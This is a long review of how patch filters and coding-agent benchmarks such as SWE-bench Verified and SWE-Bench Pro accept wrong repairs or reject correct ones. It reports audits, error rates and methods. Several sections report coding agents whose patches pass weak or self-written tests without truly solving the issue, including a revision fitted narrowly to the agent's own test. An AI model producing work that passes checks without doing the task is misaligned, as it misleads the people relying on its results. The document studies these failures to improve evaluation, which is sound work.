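A filter can reach 100% detection by rejecting every patch, or 100% retention by accepting every patch, including the overfitting ones. On the PraPR set, rejecting everything would classify 96% of patches correctly but leave no repairs. Because correct patches are scarce, rejecting one often means losing the only repair for that bug.

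*Enhancing APR with PRISM* (Song and Oh, 2025) describes the only correct patch that the repair tool TBar found for the bug Chart-1. The patch fixes a reversed condition by changing `dataset != null` to `dataset == null`. This sends passing tests down a different branch, so PATCH-SIM rejects the patch. ODS also rejects it, because the patch's features resemble those of wrong patches that alter similar conditions.

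Song and Oh designed their own filter, PRISM, to avoid rejecting correct patches. It analyses the code before and after a patch without running it, and derives 66 features that describe changes in behaviour, such as whether the patch removes a crash or makes a method always return the same value. A learning algorithm then searches for a logical formula over these features that keeps at least 90% of the correct patches in the training data and rejects as many wrong ones as possible. Song and Oh trained PRISM on five Defects4J projects and tested it on the sixth, rotating through all six.

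Song and Oh applied PRISM and competing methods to the ranked output of ten repair tools. The table counts repairs by tool and bug, so a bug that two tools fixed appears twice. Shibboleth reorders patches without removing any. The hand-written rules are also Song and Oh's, based on patterns in the formula PRISM learned.

| Filter | Correct patches kept (of 589) | Wrong patches rejected (of 1,348) | Repairs where the first patch is correct | Repairs with any correct patch left | Patches read per repair |
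|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 589 | 0 | 176 | 213 | 2.9 |
| PATCH-SIM | 392 | 223 | 127 | 156 | 3.1 |
| ODS | 160 | 1,071 | 58 | 69 | 1.4 |
| Shibboleth | 589 | 0 | 152 | 213 | 2.6 |
| Hand-written rules | 555 | 641 | 174 | 200 | 1.4 |
| PRISM | 582 | 329 | 185 | 213 | 2.5 |

PATCH-SIM cut the number of correct patches at the top of the list from 176 to 127, while PRISM raised it to 185. PATCH-SIM rejected 33% of the correct patches but only 17% of the wrong ones. The last column gives the number of patches a developer reads before reaching the first correct one, divided by the number of repairs that remain. By that measure, PATCH-SIM did slightly worse than no filter. ODS reduced reading the most, but it lost two thirds of the repairs.

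The hand-written rules are a serious alternative to PRISM. They halved the amount reviewers had to read and lost 13 of the 213 repairs, which a team short of reviewers might accept. The comparison that put PRISM ahead was also run by its own developers, who had to retrain ODS and Shibboleth on new data and lacked Shibboleth's original settings. The main finding does not depend on PRISM being best, because comparing the older filters with the unfiltered output is enough to show the losses they caused.

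### Learned checkers in 2026

Recent papers report higher accuracy. Zhang and colleagues trained ComPass on pairs of code fragments that look different but behave the same, such as a `for` loop and the equivalent `while` loop, to teach it to ignore superficial differences. On 2,274 Defects4J patches from more than 30 tools, it reached 88.35% accuracy, 87.50% precision and 88.69% recall. In *On the Effectiveness of Code Representation*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained more than 500 models on a collection of the same size to compare ways of representing code for a classifier. Graphs of a program's control and data flow did best, averaging about 83% accuracy. A model given the code as a syntax tree filtered out 87% of the overfitting patches.

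Both collections pool patches from many tools, so they may not resemble what a developer would receive after running a repair tool on a bug. *Unveiling Practical Shortcomings of Patch Overfitting Detection Techniques* (Williams, Avraam and colleagues, 2026) therefore used only patches that tools had generated under the same conditions. One of its two sets had 819 patches from ten older tools, 129 of them correct. The other had 170 patches from RepairLLaMA, a language model adapted for repair, 63 of them correct. The study compared five checkers with a developer who opens patches at random.

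If a bug has N patches, of which K are correct, the chance of finding at least one correct patch among n random picks is

1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from N. Math-30 had ten patches, four of them correct. Three random picks find a correct one 83% of the time, four picks 93% and five picks 98%. Williams and colleagues counted how many picks would give 95% confidence for each of the 45 bugs in the first set with at least one correct patch. Random picking matched or beat the checkers on 71% to 96% of those bugs, depending on the checker.

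That comparison is harsher on the checkers than it looks, because Williams and colleagues assumed that the developer would read every wrong patch a checker accepted before reaching a correct one. A checker that accepted all ten patches for Math-30 would therefore score seven, against five for random picking, even though a developer could also read the checker's list in random order. The headline percentages partly reflect this assumption.

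The checkers' errors are stronger evidence. On the first set, Invalidator, which runs extra checks on the patched program, kept 92% of the correct patches but let through 65% of the wrong ones. LLM4PatchCorrect, which uses a language model to judge patches, rejected 87% of the wrong patches but kept only 45% of the correct ones. For 21 of the 45 bugs, it discarded every correct patch. On RepairLLaMA's patches, no checker's classifications correlated with actual correctness significantly better than chance.

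Williams and colleagues did not test ComPass or PRISM. LLM4PatchCorrect runs on StarCoder-7B, a small model by the standards of late 2026, so its errors are weak evidence of how well a current frontier model would judge patches. A test of such a model on Defects4J would have to check that it isn't recalling the human fixes, which have been public for years.

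## SWE-bench and the wrong repairs its tests accept, 2023 to 2026

Agents working on SWE-bench, which appeared in October 2023, cannot run the tests that will judge their patches, whereas the repair tools that researchers compared on Defects4J could. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) pointed out in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* that the older findings about overfitting might therefore not apply to SWE-bench. Their audit and later ones found that wrong patches still pass its tests.

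### From GitHub issues to 2,294 tasks

Jimenez and colleagues took their tasks from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an issue. A developer can then propose a fix as a pull request, a set of changes that the project's maintainers may merge into the code. According to *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), the benchmark's makers collected pull requests and the issues they resolved from 12 popular Python projects. They kept only pull requests that the maintainers had merged and that also changed the project's tests, which left 2,294 tasks.

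Each pull request supplies both the reference patch (its change to the program) and the grading tests (its changes to the test files). This made it possible to build a large benchmark without writing any tests. But the developers wrote those tests to check their own fix and had no reason to anticipate mistakes in someone else's.

### SWE-bench Verified

By August 2024 the best agents solved 20% of the full benchmark and 43% of SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks. OpenAI suspected that some tasks were impossible and recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to check. Each task in a random sample of 1,699 had three reviewers. The developers had all passed a trial on tasks labelled by OpenAI staff, though they were not necessarily experts in the projects.

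The reviewers scored each task from 0 to 3 on two problems: whether the issue left too much unsaid, and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. These and other serious problems led OpenAI to remove 68.3% of tasks, leaving about 540. To make a final set of 500, OpenAI kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer over an hour and drew the rest at random.

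GPT-4o's best score was 33.2% on the new set, compared with 16% on the original benchmark. Scores also rose within each difficulty level, so OpenAI had probably removed unfair tasks, not just hard ones.

The screening was aimed at tests that reject valid repairs. Reviewers could report a test that was too easy to satisfy only in a free-text field for other problems. In one task that OpenAI presents as a good example, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, crashed when its function `kernS` received the text `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test checks that this text gives the right expression. A reviewer gave the test the best possible score because it would accept every valid solution, but it would also accept a patch that handled only that one expression, as Patch B handled only -3.

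### What the tasks contain

Brand and Denain report that 87% of the 500 tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% are refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does. Most of the tasks are small. The reviewers estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each fix.

| Estimated time | Tasks | Average lines changed in the reference patch |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 5 |
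| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | – |

The estimates may be too low. METR had engineers do four of the tasks rated under 15 minutes, and the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Four tasks are too few to correct the estimates, but the line counts support the general ordering.

Nearly half the tasks come from Django, a framework for building websites, and over 80% come from five of the 12 projects. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, so current models were probably trained on many of the solutions. A high score therefore measures skill at small, clearly described repairs in a few well-known Python projects.

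Scores also depend on how the benchmark is run. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 62.3% to 70.2% when its developers changed the software around the model. The research group Epoch AI uses only 484 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because the other 16 do not run reliably on its machines, according to the notes on its results page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The group also blocks network access and deletes the project history that follows each issue, since an agent could otherwise look up the human fix there.

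### Running the rest of the project's tests

Wang and colleagues collected all 877 passing patches from three agents on SWE-bench Verified: 311 from CodeStory, 301 from Learn-by-interact and 265 from OpenHands.

Wang and colleagues first found a flaw that was easy to correct. SWE-bench's grader ran only the test files that the developers had changed in the pull request, so it could accept a patch that broke something another file tested. Wang and colleagues instead ran all the project's test files and rejected a patch if it failed a test that the reference patch passed. They repeated such tests 20 times to remove any with unstable results, and ignored tests of coding style, such as checks for stray spaces.

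Of the 877 patches, 68 (7.8%) failed this fuller check. One was CodeStory's patch for a bug in how Django stored session data. The patch passed the tests in the changed files, but it produced data that Django's existing decoder could not read. Removing the 68 patches lowered the agents' scores by 3.8 to 5.2 percentage points. These are the best-supported false acceptances in the audit, because the tests that exposed them came from the projects' own developers.

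### PatchDiff

To find wrong patches that pass even the fuller tests, Wang and colleagues built **PatchDiff**, which automates differential testing against the reference patch.

1. The tool skips a patch that is identical to the reference apart from comments.
2. It runs the developers' tests and traces which functions they call. It selects up to ten functions that the tests call directly and that lead to the changed code, preferring those closest to the change.
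3. For each function, it gives a language model both patches and the relevant code, and asks for tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other.
4. If a test fails with both patches, the model has two chances to correct it so that it passes with the reference.
5. The tool runs each successful test 20 times with each patch. It keeps the test only if it always passes with one and fails at least once with the other.

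PatchDiff found a difference for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Running all the developers' tests had exposed only 45 of these. Two conventional test generators, Pynguin and CoverUp, found no differences on the 133 patches whose Python version they supported, while PatchDiff found differences on 56. Part of this gap comes from trouble running the older tools, since Pynguin produced tests for only three patches.

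Wang and colleagues inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 patches by hand to learn which differences were errors. They judged 22 wrong and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

One of the wrong patches concerned SymPy's two-dimensional points, which may not have imaginary coordinates. With automatic evaluation switched off, the check for imaginary numbers wrongly rejected even the ordinary point (1, 2). The developers corrected the check. CodeStory's patch instead skipped it whenever evaluation was off, which allowed (1, 2) but also points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff's test created such a point, which the reference patch rejected and CodeStory's patch accepted.

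Half of the 22 wrong patches, like this one, fixed the reported problem but broke something else. Six fixed only part of the problem, three made unrelated changes and two contained plain coding errors. The agents more often did too much than too little. Of the 77 inspected patches, 21 differed because of an additional change and only 4 because of a missing one.

### Counting the uncertain cases

In a typical uncertain case, saving a figure to a file caused a crash in Matplotlib, a plotting library. CodeStory's patch saved the figure without its canvas, the object it is drawn on, and left the canvas empty after reloading. With the reference patch, the canvas was still available after reloading. Both patches stopped the crash, and the issue does not mention what should happen to the canvas.

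The share of inspected patches that were wrong depends almost entirely on what one does with these 51 cases. The same choice affects the estimate for all 877 patches. If s is the share of the 77 that were wrong, the estimate is

(s × 260 + 23) / 877,

where 23 is the number of patches that failed the developers' fuller tests but that PatchDiff did not flag.

| Treatment of the 51 uncertain patches | Wrong among those inspected | Estimated share wrong of all 877 |
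|---|---|---|
| Count them all as correct | 22 of 77 (29%) | 11% |
| Leave them out | 22 of 26 (85%) | 28% |
| Count them all as wrong | 73 of 77 (95%) | 31% |

Wang and colleagues counted only the patches they were sure were wrong. They concluded that 11.0% of passing patches were incorrect, which inflated the agents' scores by 6.4 percentage points on average (6.2 in the paper's abstract). They blamed the uncertain cases on vague issues and called for benchmarks with clearer issues.

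The low figure is the best estimate of false acceptance, since it is unfair to fail an agent for missing an unstated requirement. The figure is probably still too low, because some of the 51 patches would surely have broken something that users relied on. The inspection also covered only patches that PatchDiff had flagged. PatchDiff ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model, and a stronger one might have flagged more.

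Wu and colleagues prefer to report the raw counts, because the estimate assumes that the 77 patches resemble the other 183. The raw counts give a lower bound without that assumption. The fuller tests exposed 68 wrong patches and the inspection found 11 more, for a total of 79 out of 877, or 9%.

### Misread logs and missing tests

Even when a suite contains the right test, the grader has to read its result correctly. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) checked both the tests and the reading of their results, and treated the two kinds of error separately.

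SWE-bench's grader determines which tests passed by searching the test output. For each project, it uses a program averaging about 23 lines that looks for a test's name next to a word such as "ok". Some Django tests print their name on one line and a description on the next, and the program recorded the description as the name. One task's list of required tests therefore included a nonexistent test called "Regression for #9362". The same error affected 55 tests in another task.

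Yu, Zhu and colleagues wrote a better program, which changed the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks. With the corrected lists, 79 leaderboard patches that had counted as passing turned out to be wrong. These false acceptances came from a faulty harness, as many of GenProg's had, rather than from poorly written developer tests.

To look for missing tests, Yu, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4o find the right place in each project's test files and write additional tests there. When a passing patch and the reference patch gave different results on a new test, two of the researchers read both patches and decided whether the original tests were too weak. They found 26 tasks with weak tests. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for these tasks, and 92 of them (16%) failed the new tests. Together the two checks exposed 169 wrong patches, slightly fewer than 79 plus 92 because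 some patches failed both.

In a task from Seaborn, another plotting library, a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values had to handle missing data. The developers' test used a pair with both values missing. IBM's agent wrote a repair that removed missing values from the x and y lists separately and raised an error if the lists then had different lengths. This repair works when both values are missing but stops with an error when only x is missing, a case that the new test added.

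The corrections changed 11 of 45 places on the Verified leaderboard. Amazon's agent had led with 55.0%, ahead of an agent called devlo with 54.2%, and both fell to 53.6%. The method can find weak tests only on tasks that at least one agent has passed, because it needs a passing patch to compare with the reference patch. At the time, 81.6% of the tasks qualified.

### Tests written against deliberately wrong patches

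The same lead researcher, Boxi Yu, later took a more aggressive approach with a different team. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) tried to make each task's tests reject as many wrong patches as possible. Their method had two stages, both using GPT-5.

In the first stage, the model read the issue, the reference patch and the original tests, and wrote new tests. It then reviewed these tests and loosened any that only the reference patch could pass, such as those requiring an exact error message. A separate program identified the lines of code that affected the fix or depended on it, and the model added tests for any of those lines that the suite did not yet run.

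In the second stage, the model wrote subtly wrong patches that still passed the developers' tests. Three models voted on whether each patch was relevant to the issue and whether it behaved differently from the reference patch. The model wrote a new test to catch each wrong patch that passed the new suite, and loosened any test that rejected a patch equivalent to the reference.

The first set of generated tests exposed at least one wrong patch on 190 tasks. Covering the remaining untested lines raised this only to 198, while the second stage, attacking the tests, raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line without checking the value it produces.

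Yu, Cao and colleagues ran the final tests on 11,041 passing patches from the 30 best agents on the Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025. The tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The agents' scores fell by 14.6 percentage points on average. The leading agent, ByteDance's TRAE, dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and from first place to fifth.

Some of the rejected patches were plainly wrong. Django's administration pages have a "Save as new" button that copies a record. The button should appear for users with permission to add records, because copying creates a new one, but the code checked for permission to change records instead. One agent's patch required both permissions. It passed because none of the original tests covered a user who could add records but not change them.

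Other rejections are open to dispute. In another Django task, the framework had to pass a database password to a separate program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches did not, but they passed the developers' test because it used a text password. The new test uses a number, so they fail. That is fair if people set numeric passwords in their configuration, but the task was to change how Django starts the other program, and a reviewer like those in the PatchDiff audit might have called these patches uncertain.

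### How many of the rejections were right

Yu, Cao and colleagues read the new tests for all 500 tasks and found over-specific tests in 53, despite earlier steps meant to prevent them. In one task, the testing tool pytest crashed when it displayed certain binary values. The developers' fix happened to limit the displayed text to 42 characters, and a new test required every patch to do the same. The researchers rewrote or removed such tests before producing the final results.

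The results are still sensitive to those 53 tasks, whose generated tests had to be repaired by hand. Excluding them, about a tenth of the tasks, reduces the number of rejected patches by nearly a quarter, from 2,184 to 1,683.

The paper gives its method's false-negative rate, the rate at which it rejects valid patches, as 10.6% (53 of 500). Wu and colleagues point out that this figure is actually the share of tasks that had a faulty new test. The share of correct patches that the final tests reject remains unknown. Two of the researchers examined 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error: 47 had faulty logic, 35 were incomplete, and 18 had smaller faults such as a wrong data type. But the scheme had no category for correct patches, so it could not show whether any had been wrongly rejected.

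The model used to write the tests also affects how many patches fail. Tests from GPT-5 and from GLM-4.7, an openly available model, each exposed a wrong patch on 31 of 50 sampled tasks. GPT-5's tests lowered the average score by 19.4 points, and GLM-4.7's lowered it by 15.9.

The 19.8% is therefore best read as the share of passing patches that fail a stricter suite, and an unknown part of those failures is mistaken. It lies within the range of 11% to 31% that the PatchDiff counts allow, though the two studies covered different agents. The tests from the earlier UTBoost work rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, about 1%, so the measured error rate depends heavily on how thoroughly the patches are checked.

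Tests for harder tasks also accept wrong repairs. SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark, requires larger changes in several programming languages, and the best agent in the study scored 45.9% on it. Yu, Cao and colleagues sampled 150 of its tasks that at least one agent had passed, and the researchers' tests exposed wrong patches on 97 of them. Scores fell by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

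### Agents that write their own tests

The audits ran generated tests on finished patches. Many agents also generate tests while they work, to choose between patches or to revise one, because a new issue rarely comes with a test. The agent then judges its patch by its own test, which may contain the same misunderstanding as the patch.

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that Wu and colleagues cite. It used 449 tasks from *TDD-Bench Verified* (Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that a related team at IBM drew from SWE-bench Verified to study whether models can write a test before anyone fixes the bug. For each task, one tool wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue, both using the same model. If the patch failed the test, the model saw the error output and revised the patch, the test or both,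 up to 15 times. The researchers then ran the developers' hidden tests.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| First patches that passed the generated test | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Further patches that passed after revision | 22 | 22 |
| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 14 | 13 |
| Total that passed the generated test | 251 | 198 |
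| Of these, failed the hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

Revision raised the overall rate by only a few points because it added few patches, and most of those were wrong. Claude's revisions produced eight correct patches, but one was for a task that already had a correct patch, and revision broke the correct patches for two other tasks. The net gain was five tasks out of 220 attempted.

One Django task shows how a revision can fit the test too closely. The administration pages displayed stored JSON data with single quotation marks, though the format requires double ones. The generated test checked one simple value. The first patch failed this test, and the revised patch passed it by converting the value to JSON. But if the conversion failed, the revised patch displayed the placeholder for an empty field. The hidden test includes a value that cannot be written as JSON, and it passes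 only if the page displays that value anyway.

The failure seems fair, since hiding an existing value is a poor result, but the issue mentioned only the quotation marks. Some of the 50 and 58 failures may therefore reflect requirements that the agent could not have known. Ahmed and colleagues did not separate bad patches from bad tests, which would have taken a large manual study, so their figures measure disagreement with the benchmark's tests more directly than they measure error.

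Hiding the generated test from the model did not solve the problem. When the model learned only whether its patch had passed, Claude's revisions produced 14 more patches that passed the generated test, but 8 of them failed the hidden tests. Giving the model the real fail-to-pass tests helped much more. Of the patches that then passed those tests, 13 of 223 from Claude and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o broke existing behaviour. Most of the problem therefore came from the quality of the tests, not from revising code to pass them.

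The experiment shows how an agent's own tests can mislead it. Its error rates are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026, because the models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Generated tests as judges

A good method for judging patches must do more than accept the reference patch. SWT-Bench, which Niels Mündler and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a system a SWE-bench issue and asks for a fail-to-pass test instead of a patch. They also tried using such tests to filter patches. According to Wu and colleagues, 47.8% of the patches that the filter accepted were correct by SWE-bench's own tests, but it kept only 20% of the correct patches.

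Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWEPatchTest*, measured the same ability with stronger models and many more patches. They selected 619 tasks in ten programming languages from SWE-bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of long programming tasks. For these they collected 82,579 patches that agents had written, and labelled 27,749 of them correct and 54,830 wrong by running each benchmark's official tests. An agent reads the issue and writes a test suite. The suite succeeds on a task only if it meets all of the following conditions:

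- it fails on the buggy program and passes with the reference patch
- it accepts every patch labelled correct
- it rejects every patch labelled wrong

The best agent, running GPT-5.6-sol, met the first condition on 59.29% of tasks (367 of 619) and all three on 9.21% (57 of 619). Most suites that met the older standard therefore misjudged at least one patch.

The second figure, 9.21%, is low partly because a suite must judge every patch for a task correctly, and the average task has 133 patches. A suite that had a 99% chance of judging each patch correctly, with independent errors, would judge all 133 correctly only about 26% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because agents tend to make similar mistakes, but the calculation shows that 9.21% does not mean the tests misjudged nine in ten patches.

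The average rates for single patches are more useful. GPT-5.6-sol's suites rejected 88.57% of the wrong patches and accepted only 50.20% of the correct ones. If an agent had equal numbers of correct and wrong patches and discarded every one that failed, at least four out of five of the patches it kept would be correct, but it would have discarded half of its correct patches. Claude Opus 4.8's suites rejected 74.12% of the wrong patches and accepted 76.47% of the correct ones. A stricter suite is better for an agent that can easily produce many patches, while an agent that has only one or two is better served by a lenient suite.

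GPT-5.6-sol's test suite for a task from Caddy, a web server, made both kinds of error. The server failed to start when its configuration listed several default network addresses. The suite ignored the order of the addresses, which the official tests check, so it accepted a patch labelled wrong. It also required an error message when the list was empty, which the task did not require, so it rejected a patch labelled correct. Across all the patches for the task, the suite rejected 66.2% of the wrong ones and accepted 49.1% of the correct ones.

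The issue did not mention the order of the addresses either, so the "wrong" patch may have been acceptable. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are only as reliable as the official tests. They used a language model and then a manual review to remove tasks with weak or over-specific tests. Errors probably remain, since the SWE-ABS tests had exposed wrong patches on nearly two thirds of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in their sample, and more than half of the 619 tasks come from that benchmark. A generated suite would lose credit for correctly rejecting a patch that the official tests wrongly accepted. The selection also left out tasks whose bug nearly every agent could reproduce, so the 59.29% understates how often such agents write a working test for an ordinary issue.

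The scores are useful for choosing training data. Lu and colleagues took a model trained on records of repair work and added records of agents writing tests. They chose the added records either by how well the tests separated correct patches from wrong ones or by whether the tests recognised the reference. With equal amounts of added data, the first method produced suites that met all three conditions on 3.23% of tasks, compared with 2.26% for the second. The model's own repairs on SWE-bench Verified improved less, from 69.5% to 70.2%, as measured by the benchmark's original tests.

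## Correct repairs that the tests refuse: the audits of 2026

The audits of SWE-bench described so far started from patches that had passed, so they could find only false acceptances. An auditor looking for false rejections has to start from the failures and check whether the tests were fair.

### Unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of that benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. It took the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

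The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%):

- In 49 tasks (35.5%), the tests were too narrow. They required a particular way of writing the fix that the issue did not ask for.
- In 26 tasks (18.8%), the tests were too wide. They checked behaviour that the issue did not mention.
- The other 7 tasks (5.1%) had miscellaneous faults.

One of the narrow tests belongs to pylint, a program that checks Python code. Its companion tool, pyreverse, draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user asked for these diagrams to include type hints, which declare what kind of value a variable holds. The developers put part of their fix in a new function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports. The function's name does not appear in the issue. If an agent solves the problem without creating a function with that name, the import fails, Python stops before it runs any test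 in the file, and the grader rejects the patch.

The example of a wide test comes from SymPy, whose function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a given number a leave the same remainder when divided by p. When a is a multiple of p, x = 0 is always a solution, but the function left it out. The developers fixed this in a pull request that also closed two other issues. The agent sees only the issue about the missing zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often fixed that issue but failed the tests for the other two.

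The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. If the engineers judged them correctly, that is a minimum for the whole set, because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. A model can pass an unfair test by guessing the expected name or remembering the developers' fix, and a task that o3 passed in this way would not have entered the sample. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 found difficult, so it is not the error rate of the whole benchmark.

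The 2024 screening for unfair tests had missed these flaws. A reviewer who reads a test next to the developers' fix can easily overlook that a different correct fix would fail it. The repeated failures of a strong model probably made the flaws easier to find.

If the 82 tasks were impossible, no tool could score above 83.6%, and the leading score of 80.9% would have been close to that limit. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign of contamination. The company stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

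### How SWE-Bench Pro tried to prevent false rejections

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) built *SWE-Bench Pro*, a benchmark of 1,865 tasks, at the data company Scale AI. The public set has 731 tasks from 11 open-source projects. Scale AI keeps another 858 tasks private to check for overfitting later, and 276 more come from code it bought from startups. The average reference patch changes 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are smaller, and 161 of its 500 need a change of only one or two lines.

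Deng and colleagues expected the developers' tests to reject valid solutions and tried to prevent this by telling the agent more. Each task has a rewritten problem statement and a list of requirements based on what the tests check. If a test checks for an exact error message, the list includes it. If the tests call particular functions or classes, the task names them in an interface section. This would have solved the problem in the pylint task, since the agent would have known to create `get_annotation`.

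Deng and colleagues measured the effect of the requirements and interface by withholding them. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with both and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% and 8.2%. They attribute the difference to false rejections, but some of it probably arose because the agents had less guidance. In one task, the agent has to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, fetch missing details from Google Books. The requirements specify which function to write, in which file, and what to do when Google Books returns more than one match. Without them, an agent has to make those decisions itself and may make some of them badly.

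OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The first figure exaggerates the rise, because it matches GPT-5's result in a run that Scale AI limited to 50 turns and a cost of $2. GPT-5 scored 41.8% with looser limits and a higher reasoning setting. The highest score on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard was 61.5% in October 2026, so the 80.3% comes from a run outside that leaderboard, probably with different agent software.

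### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken, based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

In one review, coding agents investigated each task. They could run the project's tests and read nearby code, which helped them tell real gaps in the instructions from those a careful programmer could fill by following the project's conventions. After several independent passes, a researcher made the final decision. The review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set.

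In the other, five software engineers examined each task. They formed an opinion from the problem statement, the tests and the reference patch before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%.

The faults fell into four categories:

- Overly strict tests require details of the implementation that the instructions do not give.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests check and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
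- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete patch can pass.
- Misleading prompts point the agent towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a contradiction, again from Open Library. The instructions specified one space and the hidden test required two, so an agent that followed the instructions failed.

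The engineers and the agents disagreed mainly about lenient tests. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Their totals for the other three categories, which mostly cause tests to reject correct patches, were close, at 24.7% and 23.3%.

The 30% estimate could be too low or too high. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so some broken tasks probably remain among them. The engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, which may have made them more inclined to find fault. OpenAI did not release its verdict on each task, as Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, so outsiders can neither settle the matter nor recalculate a model's score on the sound tasks alone.

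OpenAI also had a commercial interest in the result. The audit appeared as the company was releasing a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, OpenAI's Codex agent running the previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 31 points on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests, The Decoder reports. This interest is another reason to want the task-by-task verdicts, though it does not make the audit wrong, and OpenAI had criticised SWE-bench Verified for similar faults.

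OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro and named no replacement. It called for new benchmarks written by experienced developers specifically to test models. It traced the faults to the reuse of issues and pull requests, which SWE-bench also relies on.

### Two audits by outsiders

Jonathan Gabor reached a different conclusion about SWE-Bench Pro within a day of OpenAI's original recommendation. He had already audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. For that audit, described in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, he gave Claude Opus 4.5 each task's instructions, files, reference solution and tests, and asked it to rate the tests' coverage from 1 to 5. He considered tasks rated 4 or 5 generally fine and found real problems in those rated lower.

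Gabor then applied a similar method to 100 random tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, this time also looking for overly strict tests. The most common fault he found was that tests were too lenient. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let users register with an invitation and no email address. Both tests still supplied an email address, so neither checked the new feature. Gabor suspected that Scale AI had collected any code change that altered a test, even if the alteration only kept an old test working.

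He also found that the requirements often went far beyond what the tests needed and described details of the reference patch that no test checked, so an agent could ignore those details and still pass. Deng and colleagues had added the requirement lists to prevent false rejections, but the lists also introduced many instructions that the tests did not check.

Some tests require incorrect behavior. Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, once had a bug that made its "is not one of" check behave exactly like its "is one of" check. The benchmark includes tests written before the developers noticed the bug. One of them checks whether 3 is absent from the list 5, 3.14159, 4 and expects the answer "false". It therefore rejects a correct patch and accepts one that copies the developers' mistake.

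Datacurve sells data for training coding models and makes DeepSWE, a rival to SWE-Bench Pro. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, the company drew 30 random tasks from each benchmark, ran ten model configurations three times on each task, and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, the tests accepted 8.5% of the patches judged wrong and rejected 24% of those judged correct. On DeepSWE, the rates were 0.3% and 1.1%.

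Datacurve's summary on its website rounds the SWE-Bench Pro figures to 8% and 25%. It also describes that benchmark's tasks as single-file changes, although Deng and colleagues report an average of 4.1 files. Datacurve's comparison favours its own product, and the verdicts depend on a language model that could make mistakes.

The sample also covers only 30 tasks per benchmark. Ten configurations with three runs each give up to 900 patches, but an unfair test tends to reject correct patches from every model, so unfair tests in seven tasks could alone produce a rejection rate of about 23%. With so few tasks, the margin of error is roughly 15 percentage points either way. Still, the 24% is close to the share of tasks (23% to 25%) in which OpenAI's reviewers found faults that mostly harm correct patches.

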